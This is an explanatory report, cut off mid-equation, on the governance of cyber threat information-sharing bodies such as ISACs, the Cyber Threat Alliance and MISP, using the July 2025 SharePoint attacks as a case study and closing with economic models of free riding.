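# How Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Bodies Are Governed, and What That Means for AI Developers

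## What organisations share about cyber threats, and why they hold back

Cyber threat information sharing means telling other organisations about attacks on computer systems so that they can spot or stop the same attack. Companies, government agencies and independent researchers all take part. Much of the exchange runs through sharing bodies, meaning any organisation, platform or group that separate organisations or people use to pass this information to one another. Some are member-run associations serving one industry, such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) of the United States. Others are government data feeds, company platforms or private mailing lists. Each has to decide who may join, what members are obliged to do, who may see which information, and what part the state plays. These rules matter because a report that protects the recipient can embarrass or endanger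 the sender.

### One attack, seen in pieces

On the evening of 18 July 2025, the European security company Eye Security received an alert from a customer's server running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Someone had planted a file on the server. According to Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025), the analysts first suspected a stolen password. But the logs showed no successful login, and the request that delivered the file was made to look as if it came from the site's sign-out page. The analysts traced this to two flaws that had come to light at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Used together, the flaws let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. The planted file only leaked the server's cryptographic keys, which an attacker could use to forge trusted requests even after the owner had installed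 Microsoft's fix.

Eye Security then scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers worldwide and found over 400 that attackers had broken into. It published its first findings at about 02:00 UTC on 19 July, roughly eight hours after identifying the file and five hours before the next wave of attacks began.

Others already had possible evidence of the attacks. The antivirus company ESET had blocked an attempt to use one of the two flaws in Germany on 17 July. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS training institute, found a request for the abused SharePoint page in data from decoy servers, dated 16 July, though it may not have been an attack. ProPublica reported that Microsoft later traced the first exploitation to 7 July. Eye Security was therefore the first to recognise a mass campaign, some days after the earliest intrusions. Nobody can know whether pooling this evidence would have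 exposed the campaign sooner, but such pooling is much of what sharing bodies are for.

### What there was to tell

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. The SharePoint case produced four kinds, including indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can search for or block.

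| Kind | In the SharePoint attacks | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The attackers' internet addresses; the name and hash (a digital fingerprint) of the planted file | Block the addresses, search for the file |
| Method | Enter without a login, plant a file, steal the keys, return later | Watch for the same behaviour under any file name |
| Weakness | Two SharePoint flaws that work in combination | Check whether its own servers have them |
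| Defence | Microsoft's patch, then new keys and a restart | Apply the same steps |

Indicators are usually the least sensitive of the four, because an attacker's internet address reveals little about the victim. But Johnson and colleagues point out that network data in bulk can expose how an organisation has arranged its systems and which security tools it uses, and that raw logs may contain passwords or parts of financial transactions. They advise organisations to share the attacker's addresses and remove their own. An account of the method is harder to clean up, because a frank description of how the intruder got in also reveals what the victim failed to prevent. Details of a weakness are dangerous because attackers can use them against everyone who has yet to install the fix. Eye Security masked some details while victims were recovering and never named the victims.

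Indicators also go stale fastest. The waves of 17, 18 and 19 July each came from a different address, and Eye Security added nine more addresses over the following days. It found the planted file under several other names and warned readers that "the filename can be anything". The flaws also let attackers run commands in the server's memory without planting a file. On 24 July the company added searches for a pattern of behaviour in which a SharePoint web server opens a command prompt, which then starts PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. Descriptions of an attacker's methods stay useful longer because methods are harder to change than filenames. Knowledge of a weakness stays useful as long as there are unpatched machines, and Eye Security still counted over 8,000 exposed servers in its late-July update.

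The skill needed to use the information runs roughly the other way. A small team can feed a list of addresses into a firewall. The behavioural searches came ready-made for three commercial security products, so they helped organisations that had one of those products and someone able to judge the results. Even the defensive step of replacing the keys took some skill. Eye Security had to correct its own instructions for doing it, and advised owners with more complicated set-ups to consult a specialist. Johnson and colleagues say that outside information has value only to the extent that the recipient can act on it, and that a high-volume feed can overwhelm a team without the staff and tools to process it.

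Early warnings are often partly wrong, too. Eye Security at first believed that the attackers were using new, unpatched flaws. Ten days later, after an outside researcher objected, it concluded that they had used the older pair, which Microsoft had patched on 8 July. ProPublica reported that hackers had found a way around that patch, but Eye Security thought the patch should have stopped the waves of attacks it observed. Johnson and colleagues want an indicator to be timely, relevant to the recipient, accurate, specific and clear enough to act on. A warning sent within eight hours will seldom meet all five criteria, so a sharing body has to decide how much error to accept in return for speed.

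### What sharing gains and what it costs

The chief benefit of sharing is earlier warning, which allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase Johnson and colleagues take from the security specialist Tony Sager. Sharing also saves duplicated work. On 20 July, DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, began working with Eye Security. The timeline in DIVD's *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025) records shared scanning and warnings to victims, sent directly or through trusted third parties. Without such cooperation, each victim would have had to work out the attack alone. Nussbaum argues in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Success Stories* that if victims warn others quickly, attackers can reuse a tool for less time and must spend more on new ones. Sharing also protects some organisations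 that never saw the warning, because each repaired server is one fewer from which an attack can spread.

Against this stand several costs, most of which fall on the sender.

Shared information can leak to attackers. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security firms advance details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the program had helped Chinese state-linked hackers, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, which relayed a Bloomberg story. The leak is only suspected, but Microsoft has changed the program's rules, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. Firms in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including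 China, now get a written description instead of working exploit code. Honest firms in those countries lose material they could have used to test their defences. Attackers can also change their methods to avoid detection if defenders reveal how they monitor their systems.

Lawyers worry about lawsuits and regulators. Shared logs may contain personal data or material protected by contract, and an honest account of a break-in could be used as evidence that the company's security was poor. For *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018), Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed 16 practitioners and experts. They concluded that organisations must be able to trust that the information they share won't be used against them in this way. The US Congress tried to ease these legal concerns with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies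 that share threat information.

Organisations also hold back to protect their reputation, since customers may think less of a company that admits to a break-in. Removing the sender's name helps, but Johnson and colleagues note that recipients trust an anonymous report less and cannot tell whether two such reports come from two sources or from one source twice.

Sharing may also help rivals, who receive for free what the sender paid analysts to find. Nussbaum points to free riding, in which organisations take information from a sharing body but contribute little or nothing. Some industries have found ways to share despite rivalry. Sedenberg and Dempsey note that antivirus companies agreed to exchange virus signatures (the patterns their products use to recognise malicious software) and to compete on ease of use and support.

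Most of the benefits, by contrast, go to the recipients. Nussbaum observes that executives who are not security specialists can see the costs as more concrete than the benefits, and this imbalance gives them good reason to. Eye Security's openness is a poor guide to what other organisations will share. It sells security monitoring, so a widely read report on a major attack is good publicity, and it says its software had probably stopped the attack on its customer. The victims of a successful break-in know the most about it and have the least to gain from describing it.

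### Labels and formats

A sender can limit some of these risks by stating how far a report may travel, usually with the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government body devised the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) now maintains it. RED information is for the individual recipients alone, such as the people in a meeting. Recipients may pass AMBER information to colleagues and clients who need it, unless the sender marks it AMBER+STRICT, which keeps it inside the recipient's organisation. GREEN information may circulate within the wider security community but not on public channels, and CLEAR information may go to anyone. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient who wants to share information more widely than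 its label allows must ask the source. The labels have no legal force, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so they depend on good faith or a separate contract. A labelled report can also travel further than its sender expects. On CISA's reading, the managers of an ISAC may forward an AMBER report sent to the ISAC to its whole membership, however large, although an ordinary member who receives one may not forward it to another member.

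The usual standards for exchange between machines are STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). STIX is a common language for describing threats, written in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions from one system to another, though STIX records can also travel by other means, according to OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression*. Both standards began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the members of OASIS, a standards consortium, approved version 2.1 of each on 10 June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). One organisation's security software can use them to send the hash of a malicious file to another's, which can start searching for the file without anyone retyping anything. This helps most with short-lived indicators.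 It helps less if partners use different formats, and adopting a format takes money and time that small organisations may not have. The standards also leave a gap in the handling rules, because FIRST lets the designers of each automated exchange decide how to apply its colour labels.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" loosely to cover incident reporting and incident response as well. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, separates the three for AI companies, and the distinction holds just as well for cybersecurity. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, runs in several directions, and aims to prevent the next attack. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law usually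 requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an attack and recovering from it. Eye Security was responding to an incident when it cut its customer's server off from the network. Its warning to national response teams about other victims was information sharing, even though government bodies received it, because no rule required it.

The Forum warns that a sharing body's members will sensibly say less if joining can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's own members have an interest in narrow reporting rules for AI, since they would have to comply with them, but Microsoft's reported change to its early-warning scheme points to the same problem. A security firm that received details from Microsoft in confidence could be legally required to pass them to its government, and Microsoft responded by giving such firms less.

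### Trust, diversity and openness

Sedenberg and Dempsey sort sharing bodies into seven models, but three dimensions are enough to compare how these bodies deal with organisations' reluctance to share.

Trust is the confidence that makes people willing to send information and to act on it. Sedenberg and Dempsey stress that senders must believe nobody will misuse the information, and recipients must believe it is sound. Some bodies also need reciprocity, the expectation or rule that those who receive information contribute it too.

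Diversity is the degree to which participants differ in industry, size, skill, country or type of organisation. Members from one industry tend to face the same attackers, so each other's reports are relevant. Members of a mixed group see more kinds of attack, and some attacks cross industries, as the SharePoint campaign did by reaching any organisation that ran the vulnerable software. But mixing can also reduce trust. *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem* (Bakis and Wang, 2017) describes a Massachusetts group of universities, companies and government. Its more sophisticated members came to fear that less skilled ones would accidentally expose shared information, and some key members lost trust in the group. Bakis sat on the group's steering committee, so this is an insider's judgement.

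Openness is how easily newcomers can join and how far shared information may travel. Johnson and colleagues describe informal communities that anyone can subscribe to, and which generally don't guarantee the quality of what members post. At the closed end are formal bodies that charge fees, set eligibility rules and probation periods, and vet newcomers, often requiring a recommendation from an existing member. Openness is separate from diversity. One body might admit any bank that applies but nobody else, while another might hand-pick twenty people from twenty industries.

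Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded from their interviews that as a group grows, its members share less, and what they share is less sensitive. If they are right, sharing bodies have to choose between receiving sensitive information and having a broad membership. A decoy-server project, an antivirus company and a monitoring firm held the early traces of the SharePoint attacks, and a small circle of trusted peers could easily have left out one or more of them. Their evidence, though, comes from 16 interviews about sharing in the United States. Small groups also differ from large ones in more than size, since their members have usually chosen one another and often knew one another beforehand. The question is therefore whether a body must stay small and selective to receive sensitive information, or whether rules that provide for stricter labels, anonymous submission or closed sub-groups might preserve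 some of that confidence in a large one.

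## The main kinds of sharing body and their rules

The rules a sharing body can adopt depend largely on who set it up and who belongs to it, and Sedenberg and Dempsey distinguish seven models mainly on that basis. These are government-run bodies, industry-run bodies formed at a government's prompting, exchanges that companies started among themselves, private groups of individual security professionals, open platforms, commercial security products that include threat information, and commercial services that act on threat information for customers. The classification describes the United States in 2017, and some of the bodies in it have since changed their rules.

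### Government programmes

An agency that runs its own programme sets the terms alone. The main US example is Automated Indicator Sharing, a computer-to-computer feed that the Department of Homeland Security built and CISA now runs. According to Bakis and Wang, companies, ISACs, ISAOs, public bodies and foreign partners can all use STIX and TAXII to receive indicators from the department's operations centre and send back their own. Participation is voluntary, and an organisation can take the feed without adding to it. The government pays for the service, but participants must connect their own systems, which some of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees complained was hard.

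Other federal programmes gave better information to fewer recipients. The department's Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program sent out analysts' reports, which take longer to produce than a list of addresses but explain more. *Polycentric Regulatory Models for the Safeguarding of Personal Data Privacy and IP* (Housen-Couriel, 2020) describes the programme as free and open to US and foreign organisations. Each one signed an agreement that covered the exchange of anonymised information and gave the organisation some protection from lawsuits. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services passed on classified information. In 2017 only AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon and the contractor Leidos received it directly, and they used it to protect their customers. By contrast, anyone with a referral from a member could join the email list of one of the Secret Service's regional task forces on electronic crime,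 but only the Secret Service could post to it.

Limits on passing information along vary in the same way. Much of what federal agencies send out carries a Traffic Light Protocol label, and some of it is "for official use only". Classified material may go only to people with security clearance who work on approved networks and premises.

Governments can offer things that no private body has. An intelligence agency may know which foreign state is behind an attack, and the police can arrest the attacker. But companies are wary of an agency that may also regulate or prosecute them, and secrecy rules slow the sharing of government information with companies. Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that companies sent the government relatively little, and that what they got back was often too old or too vague to use.

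### Sector centres

The second model began with a plan for a single centre. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting power, banking, transport and other systems the country depends on. According to a white paper explaining the directive (Clinton Administration, 1998), officials were to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to create one private information sharing and analysis centre. It would collect reports from companies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. It would also relay the government's warnings to companies. Industry would decide the design, but the white paper suggested modelling the centre on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, so that it would have technical experts and no part in regulation or policing.

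Industry used its freedom to build many centres instead of one. The directive probably encouraged this by giving each sector its own lead department, such as the Treasury for banking, and having that department work with an industry representative. Nineteen information technology companies had formed the fourth centre by January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001). Sedenberg and Dempsey counted more than 20 centres in 2017.

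The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) has been described as the standard example of success. It had 7,000 members in October 2017. Banks, credit unions, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and trade associations can join, as can certain suppliers once the centre has vetted them. FS-ISAC bases annual dues on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges from assets, revenue and the number of clearing customers.

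Each member's dues place it in a tier, which determines how much access it gets. In FS-ISAC's current list of benefits, firms in the top tier, Tier S, get unlimited accounts on the platform that holds the centre's alerts and reports, while Tier 1 firms get 100 and Tier 5 firms get 10. An FS-ISAC chart for 2025 gives Tier 6 firms four. Smaller members still receive the alerts and can join the chat channels and the twice-monthly threat calls. From Tier 4 down, however, automated feeds cost extra, and a firm's head of security can't attend the confidential monthly meeting for these executives. Tier 5 firms have no place on the committees that set each region's cyber threat level. FS-ISAC therefore has a smaller circle inside a very large membership, and it admits firms to that circle by size, as measured for the dues, so a small credit union with excellent analysts would not qualify.

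Members mainly have to pay fees and keep shared information confidential. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, nobody may pass AMBER or RED information outside the membership. This is stricter than the ordinary AMBER label, which allows sharing with clients. The platform distributes members' reports without naming the firm that sent them. FS-ISAC's *Managed Security Services Provider Subscriber Agreement* also bars other members from using a firm's information in a way that identifies the firm as the source without its consent.

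Other centres use similar rules with local variations. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves research and education, tells members to remove its name and members' names before forwarding anything. A source can add further limits, such as the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not say who said it. Members may fear that sharing will help their rivals, so *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from an Australian centre for critical infrastructure, bars them from using anything they learn through the centre to gain a competitive advantage over one another. This rule is hard to enforce, since a company can seldom prove why a rival made a decision, but it gives a harmed member grounds for complaint.

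Most US centres get their funding from member fees, federal grants or both, according to Bakis and Wang. Fees can be hardest on the smallest members. CI-ISAC's 2026 fees run from A$1,500 for members with revenue below A$10 million to A$45,000 for those with more than A$5 billion. The smallest members therefore pay a share of their revenue at least sixteen times that of the largest, although non-profit organisations and public health bodies can get a discount.

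Members of a sector centre face the same attackers and may also depend on one another. Banks, for example, compete for customers but also trade with one another, so each would suffer if another failed. The weak point is reciprocity, because members can't easily see who contributes and who only receives when a centre sets no minimum contribution and hides the names of those who send reports.

### The 2015 addition

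Some companies fitted none of the recognised sectors. In February 2015 President Barack Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to encourage Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations (ISAOs), a term from a 2002 law. An ISAO could form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to one new threat (Federal Register, 2015). Its members could be public or private, and it could operate for profit. An outside organisation would write voluntary standards on contracts, procedures and privacy.

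Groups soon appeared for legal services, sport, and regions such as Maryland and Southern California. The name "ISAO" is a poor guide to a group's rules, because Bakis and Wang note that it can cover anything from an informal club to a chartered body much like an ISAC. The White House fact sheet *Executive Order Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* mentions that existing ISACs could count as ISAOs, and so could a single company that shares information among its customers. The administration wanted to give companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information, and it created the category partly to define which exchanges would qualify.

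### Peer groups of companies

In the third model, companies decide to share without prompting from government. The Cyber Threat Alliance has the most explicit rules on what members owe. Four competing security companies, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, started it in 2014 under an informal agreement. *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, describes how the founders then worked through bylaws and legal forms with advice from people who knew the ISACs and ISAOs. In 2017 the alliance became a non-profit, with Cisco and Check Point as additional founders and Michael Daniel, formerly Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, as president. *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) lists 39 member companies as of 17 November 2026, and the alliance is still recruiting.

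Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance must contribute to keep their access. Daniel explained the original scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An observable, such as an address or a file hash, earned five points if it was new to the alliance. Each piece of context, such as the suspected group or the targeted industry, earned ten.

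Members that added context to their observables could meet the quota with fewer of them. A member that sent only new observables without context needed 2,000 a day. With one piece of context, each item was worth 15 points and the member needed 667. With three pieces, it needed 286. However, the score measured novelty and detail, so a company could in principle have met its quota with new but trivial findings. Daniel said the alliance would refine the formula as it learned what members found most useful.

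The minimum has apparently changed since then. SOCRadar, a member, describes a weekly requirement and says it must leave out personal data. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, reports that his company, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week. The old rule came to 70,000 points a week, or 14,000 bare indicators, so a member sending several thousand would have met it only by adding plenty of context.

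Unlike FS-ISAC, the alliance tags each contribution with the name of the company that sent it. Jenkins argues in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that members must therefore stand by what they submit. The difference makes sense because a bank would be identifying itself as the victim of a break-in, while a security company is usually describing an attack on a customer, whose identity the alliance discourages it from revealing.

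Members may build what they receive into their own products, which is how the information reaches the public. They also show one another unpublished research, usually 24 to 72 hours before release, so that everyone can prepare defences. No label or score can stop a rival from publishing first, but Jenkins says members have come to trust one another not to do so, and he counts more than 215 reports shared this way since May 2018. He was the alliance's chief analytic officer, so his judgment that the model works is not impartial, but members probably would not have kept sharing unpublished work if rivals had often stolen it.

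A hospital or town council with no stream of threat data could never meet the quota, so it benefits only as a customer of a member. AMTSO, an association for the testing of security software, has a softer quota for its exchange of malicious files. It asks members to send at least 200 samples a day for full access, but national response teams and other non-members can contribute too, and its staff contact anyone who sends poor material.

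Sedenberg and Dempsey found in 2017 that Facebook's ThreatExchange also had a closed membership and required its members to take part. It grew out of Facebook's efforts to stop malicious spam that was also hitting other large internet companies. Its members were mainly big peers such as Pinterest, Twitter and Tumblr, and their contract with Facebook controlled what they could do with the data. Unlike the alliance, which was an independent body, the exchange was owned and run by Facebook itself. This arrangement spares members the work of setting up an organisation, but it makes the exchange depend on one company's continued interest. In October 2017 the ThreatExchange homepage had not been updated for more than a year.

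### Small groups of vetted individuals

In the fourth model, people join as individuals rather than through their employers, so they stay in the group when they change jobs. Sedenberg and Dempsey give the example of Operations Security Trust. In 2017 its website said that it "does not accept applications for membership". Instead, existing members nominate people they are already working with to keep the internet secure.

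After a candidate is nominated, members may be asked to vouch for them. Some groups require only the nomination, others require two or three members to vouch, and some require the people vouching to work for different employers from the candidate, which stops a single company from filling a group with its own staff. Vouching also gives members a reason to be careful, since they will look bad if someone they recommended leaks something.

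Members are expected to help one another more than to supply data. They tell the group about attacks still in progress, which means admitting weaknesses, and they ask for advice and pass on what worked. Rules of conduct limit what members may share outside the group, but compliance depends on their good faith and their wish to stay in the group. Running such a group requires little beyond the members' time.

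These groups are probably the best of the seven at handling sensitive information quickly. They are also the hardest to join for a competent person who knows nobody inside. Their secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether they work well, and it is unclear how much employers know about, or approve of, what their staff disclose. Some of the benefit reaches others when a member who also belongs to an ISAC shares the general lesson there without the confidential details.

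### Open platforms

Open platforms drop most of these checks. The Spamhaus Project, for example, publishes lists of internet addresses that send spam or belong to hijacked computers, partly free and partly by subscription. Users need not contribute data. The rules on such platforms deal mainly with the format of the data, and users trust the data because anyone can inspect it and report errors.

Sedenberg and Dempsey put MISP, originally the Malware Information Sharing Platform, in this group as well. Researchers from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the Belgian military and NATO first developed it. It is free software that an organisation can install on its own server and link to other people's servers. The contributor of a record chooses how far it travels:

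| Setting | Who can see the record |
|---|---|
| Your organisation only | Members of the contributor's organisation |
| This community only | All organisations on the same server, plus those that run servers linked directly to it |
| Connected communities | As above, plus the other organisations on the directly linked servers and those that run servers one link further away |
| All communities | Everyone the network of linked servers can reach |
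| Sharing group | A named list of organisations, which may use different servers |

The software enforces these limits by lowering the setting as a record moves. A record marked for connected communities becomes "this community only" when it arrives at the next server, and "your organisation only" at the one after that, where it stops. Contributors can also set a narrower limit on one item inside a record, such as an address that would identify a victim, and share the rest more widely. Unlike a colour label, these restrictions don't depend on the recipient remembering them, but anyone who can see a record can still copy it into an email.

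MISP's code is open to everyone, but many of the communities that use it are closed. Whoever hosts a server decides who gets an account, whether members must contribute, and who pays for hosting. MISP is therefore better seen as a tool that several kinds of body use. The Spamhaus lists are a clearer example of the fifth model.

Open platforms cost little to use and are easy to scrutinise, but attackers can read them too. *Sharing Is Caring: Hurdles and Prospects of Open, Crowd-Sourced Cyber Threat Intelligence* argues that people overstate the risk to contributors' confidentiality. The study examined about a million MISP records from 2014 to 2022. It proposes that simple cleaning of shared information or a redesign of sharing systems would remove much of the risk. These measures would help more with indicators than with accounts of how an attacker got in.

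### Products and services

The last two models reach organisations that would never join a sharing body. A business that buys antivirus software receives threat information as updates, and the vendor has already decided what to block. ESET's software stopped one of the early attempts to attack SharePoint in July 2025 this way. A business can go further and buy a service, in which a firm watches its systems and responds to threats, as Eye Security's customer did.

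The customer's fee covers everything, and the contract sets out what the firm may do with the data it collects. The firm gathers traces of attacks from many customers' systems and uses them to protect others. Some firms also pass these findings to a body such as the Cyber Threat Alliance. Even a small company with no analysts can therefore contribute without any extra work.

Buyers, however, have no real say in how these products and services work beyond choosing whether to renew. Sedenberg and Dempsey call them black boxes. Customers find it hard to judge whether one is worth its price, and they can't check what a vendor knows but doesn't share.

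### The models compared

| Model | Size | Vetting | Reciprocity | Openness | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | From a handful of companies to very many | From a referral or signed agreement to security clearance | Not required | Depends on how secret the material is | Runs it and pays |
| Sector centre or ISAO | From dozens to thousands | Eligibility checks, a contract and usually a fee | Hoped for, seldom required | Mostly closed to non-members | Encouraged its creation; often exchanges information with it |
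| Company peer group | Dozens | The group or its sponsor approves each company | Required, sometimes scored | Closed | None in running it |
| Vetted individuals | Small by design | Nomination and often vouching | Expected of each person | Closed and often secret | No formal role |
| Open platform | No limit | Little or none | Voluntary | Open | Sometimes supports development |
| Commercial product | All customers | Purchase | The product may send data back | Paying customers only | None needed |
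| Commercial service | All clients | Purchase and contract | The firm may reuse clients' data | Paying clients only | May supply classified information to some firms |

The large bodies ask for little in return, and those that require members to contribute are smaller. This does not prove that a large body cannot require contributions. The Cyber Threat Alliance grew from 12 contributing members in 2017 to 39 members of all classes while keeping a minimum contribution. However, all of its members are in the business of collecting threat data.

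### Where the classification strains

Sharing bodies often fit more than one row of the table. Sedenberg and Dempsey class the Advanced Cyber Security Center, the Massachusetts group that struggled with its mixed membership, as a privately sponsored exchange because a consulting firm created it. Bakis and Wang treat the same group as a regional ISAO. The ISAO Standards Organization, which followed from the 2015 order, lists the Cyber Threat Alliance on its website, although companies founded the alliance before that order. A company that sells a commercial service and shares threat information among its customers could also call itself an ISAO under the White House's description.

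FS-ISAC combines several sharing models. It has dozens of standing groups and email lists for particular regions and lines of business, and eight of the largest US banks formed their own closer group in 2016. Commercial security providers join under a separate agreement. Members can take automated feeds in MISP's format. FS-ISAC also manages the CERES Forum, a separate exchange for central banks and regulators, which has its own agreement and allows anonymous submissions. This lets supervisors share with one another without joining the discussions of the banks they supervise, which might say less if they were present.

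The European Central Bank's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* sets out a financial-sector exchange under the bank that mixes the models more deliberately. Each member has its own server running MISP, an open-source tool, linked to a central server that Luxembourg's incident response centre provides. A commercial company supplies additional intelligence as a paid service through its own portal.

Sedenberg and Dempsey allow for such mixtures, since they regard vetting and required participation as choices that any kind of organisation can make. The classification is therefore more useful for finding out who started a body than for predicting how it will behave. To predict that, one has to look at the rules of each forum within the body, because a member of FS-ISAC may say things in the security chiefs' meeting that it would not post to the whole membership.

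The government's role can be just as hard to define. The 1998 directive called for a private centre, but the telecommunications industry already had a joint centre, set up in 1984, where government and company staff worked together. According to *Telecommunications Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, by the presidential advisory committee NSTAC, officials agreed in January 2000 that this centre was already doing an ISAC's main work, and it took on the role that March. In May 2026 eight companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, announced a second centre, the C2 ISAC, a non-profit whose first board consists of their heads of security. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) attributes the move to the need for faster and more usable information and describes the new centre as building on the old one. The companies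 may also have wanted to share information without the government present, but they have not said so.

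## What economic models predict about group size and free riding

A member that shares information bears most of the costs, while other members get most of the benefits, so each member of a sharing body has an incentive to free ride. Economists have been modelling this problem since soon after the first ISACs opened, and two of the best-known early models give opposite predictions about whether firms will share at all.

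### Two firms that split the work

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms, each with one set of data to protect, such as customer records. A breach costs a firm a fixed sum. Spending on security lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so a firm spends until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. When the firms share information, some fraction of what one spends also protects the other. The model assumes that learning from a partner how to block an attack either reduces the benefit a firm gets from further spending of its own or leaves it unchanged.

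Sharing therefore never makes a firm spend more, and usually makes it spend less. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of the partner's information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own and passes on half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.67 and gets the other 3.33 from its partner's information, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

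In the general version, sharing can raise or lower a firm's security. Under one of the formulas Gordon and colleagues tried, a firm facing a loss of 100 that receives 3 units of help cuts its spending from 9 to 4, yet its chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. Under another, spending drops from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off in the second case because it saves more on security than it loses in extra expected damage. But the result might be worse for a government that promotes sharing to protect the power grid, because the firm's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else who depends on the grid.

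All of this assumes that somebody enforces the agreed amount of sharing. If the firms choose for themselves, Gordon and colleagues conclude, neither shares anything, even though sharing in this model is free and causes no leaks, embarrassment or lost customers. This is because when one firm shares more, its partner spends less on security and so has less to share in return. Even with enforcement, both firms spend too little, because neither counts the protection that its spending gives the other.

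Under the paper's remedy, the sharing body would bill each member for the others' actual breach losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then have an incentive to do what is best for the group, and the charges and payments would balance on average. But the body would need to know each member's losses and how spending affects its risk, information that firms are reluctant to give. It also seems unlikely that many companies would sign a contract making them liable for a competitor's breach.

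### Rivals with customers to reassure

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes customers' reactions in its model of two firms that sell competing products. Each firm decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then both set prices. If information a firm has shared leaks out, it loses customers, some of them to its rival. But customers also feel safer with a firm that learns from its rival's experience, so demand for its product rises.

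In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, one firm's sharing encourages the other's. If firm A shares more, firm B becomes more attractive to customers and raises its price, which lets A raise its own price without losing as much business. B then has reason to share more and invest more in security. Because part of the gain comes from weaker price competition, Gal-Or and Ghose predict the most sharing where products are close substitutes. They also predict more among larger firms, which benefit from any improvement across more sales. In the model, firms share more when one commits to sharing before its rival joins than when both decide at the same time, which is an argument for building a new body around a few committed founders.

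The result depends heavily on how customers react. If a rival's shared information reduced demand for a firm's product instead of raising it, neither firm would share. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it cuts the rival's cost on each sale, because the rival then lowers its prices. Buyers of a security product may well care whose threat data goes into it. People seem much less likely to choose a bank for what it tells FS-ISAC, whose platform hides the names of the banks that send reports. The model therefore suits the Cyber Threat Alliance better than most sector centres.

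Customers also pay more under this arrangement. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that sharing leaves society better off overall, and that firms share too little on their own. They would let a sharing body coordinate how much its members share and invest, but not their prices. They assume that whatever a firm shares is true.

The disagreement with Gordon and colleagues is about what another firm's information does for the firm that receives it. If the information replaces the firm's own security work, free riding follows, but if it wins customers, firms have a reason to share. Both effects could operate in the same industry. Neither model can be used to predict the effects of group size, because each has exactly two firms that make their choice once.

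### When members meet again

Members of a sharing body deal with one another for years, so Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, modelled any number of firms that repeatedly choose whether to share information. Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm gains by concealing what it knows, whatever the others do, although all the firms would be better off if everyone shared. Repetition can make sharing worthwhile, because members can make their later sharing depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

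A stripped-down version of the game shows how. Each of n members decides in every round whether to share. Sharing costs a member c, and each member gains b from every other member that shares. If all of them share, each earns (n − 1)b − c per round. A member that conceals for one round saves the cost and earns (n − 1)b. Now suppose that a single defection ends all sharing for good, so the defector gets that amount once and nothing afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a member gives to the next round compared with the present one. Honest sharing is then worth ((n − 1)b − c)/(1 − δ) in total, and this is at least as much as the one-off gain from concealing when

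δ ≥ c / ((n − 1)b).

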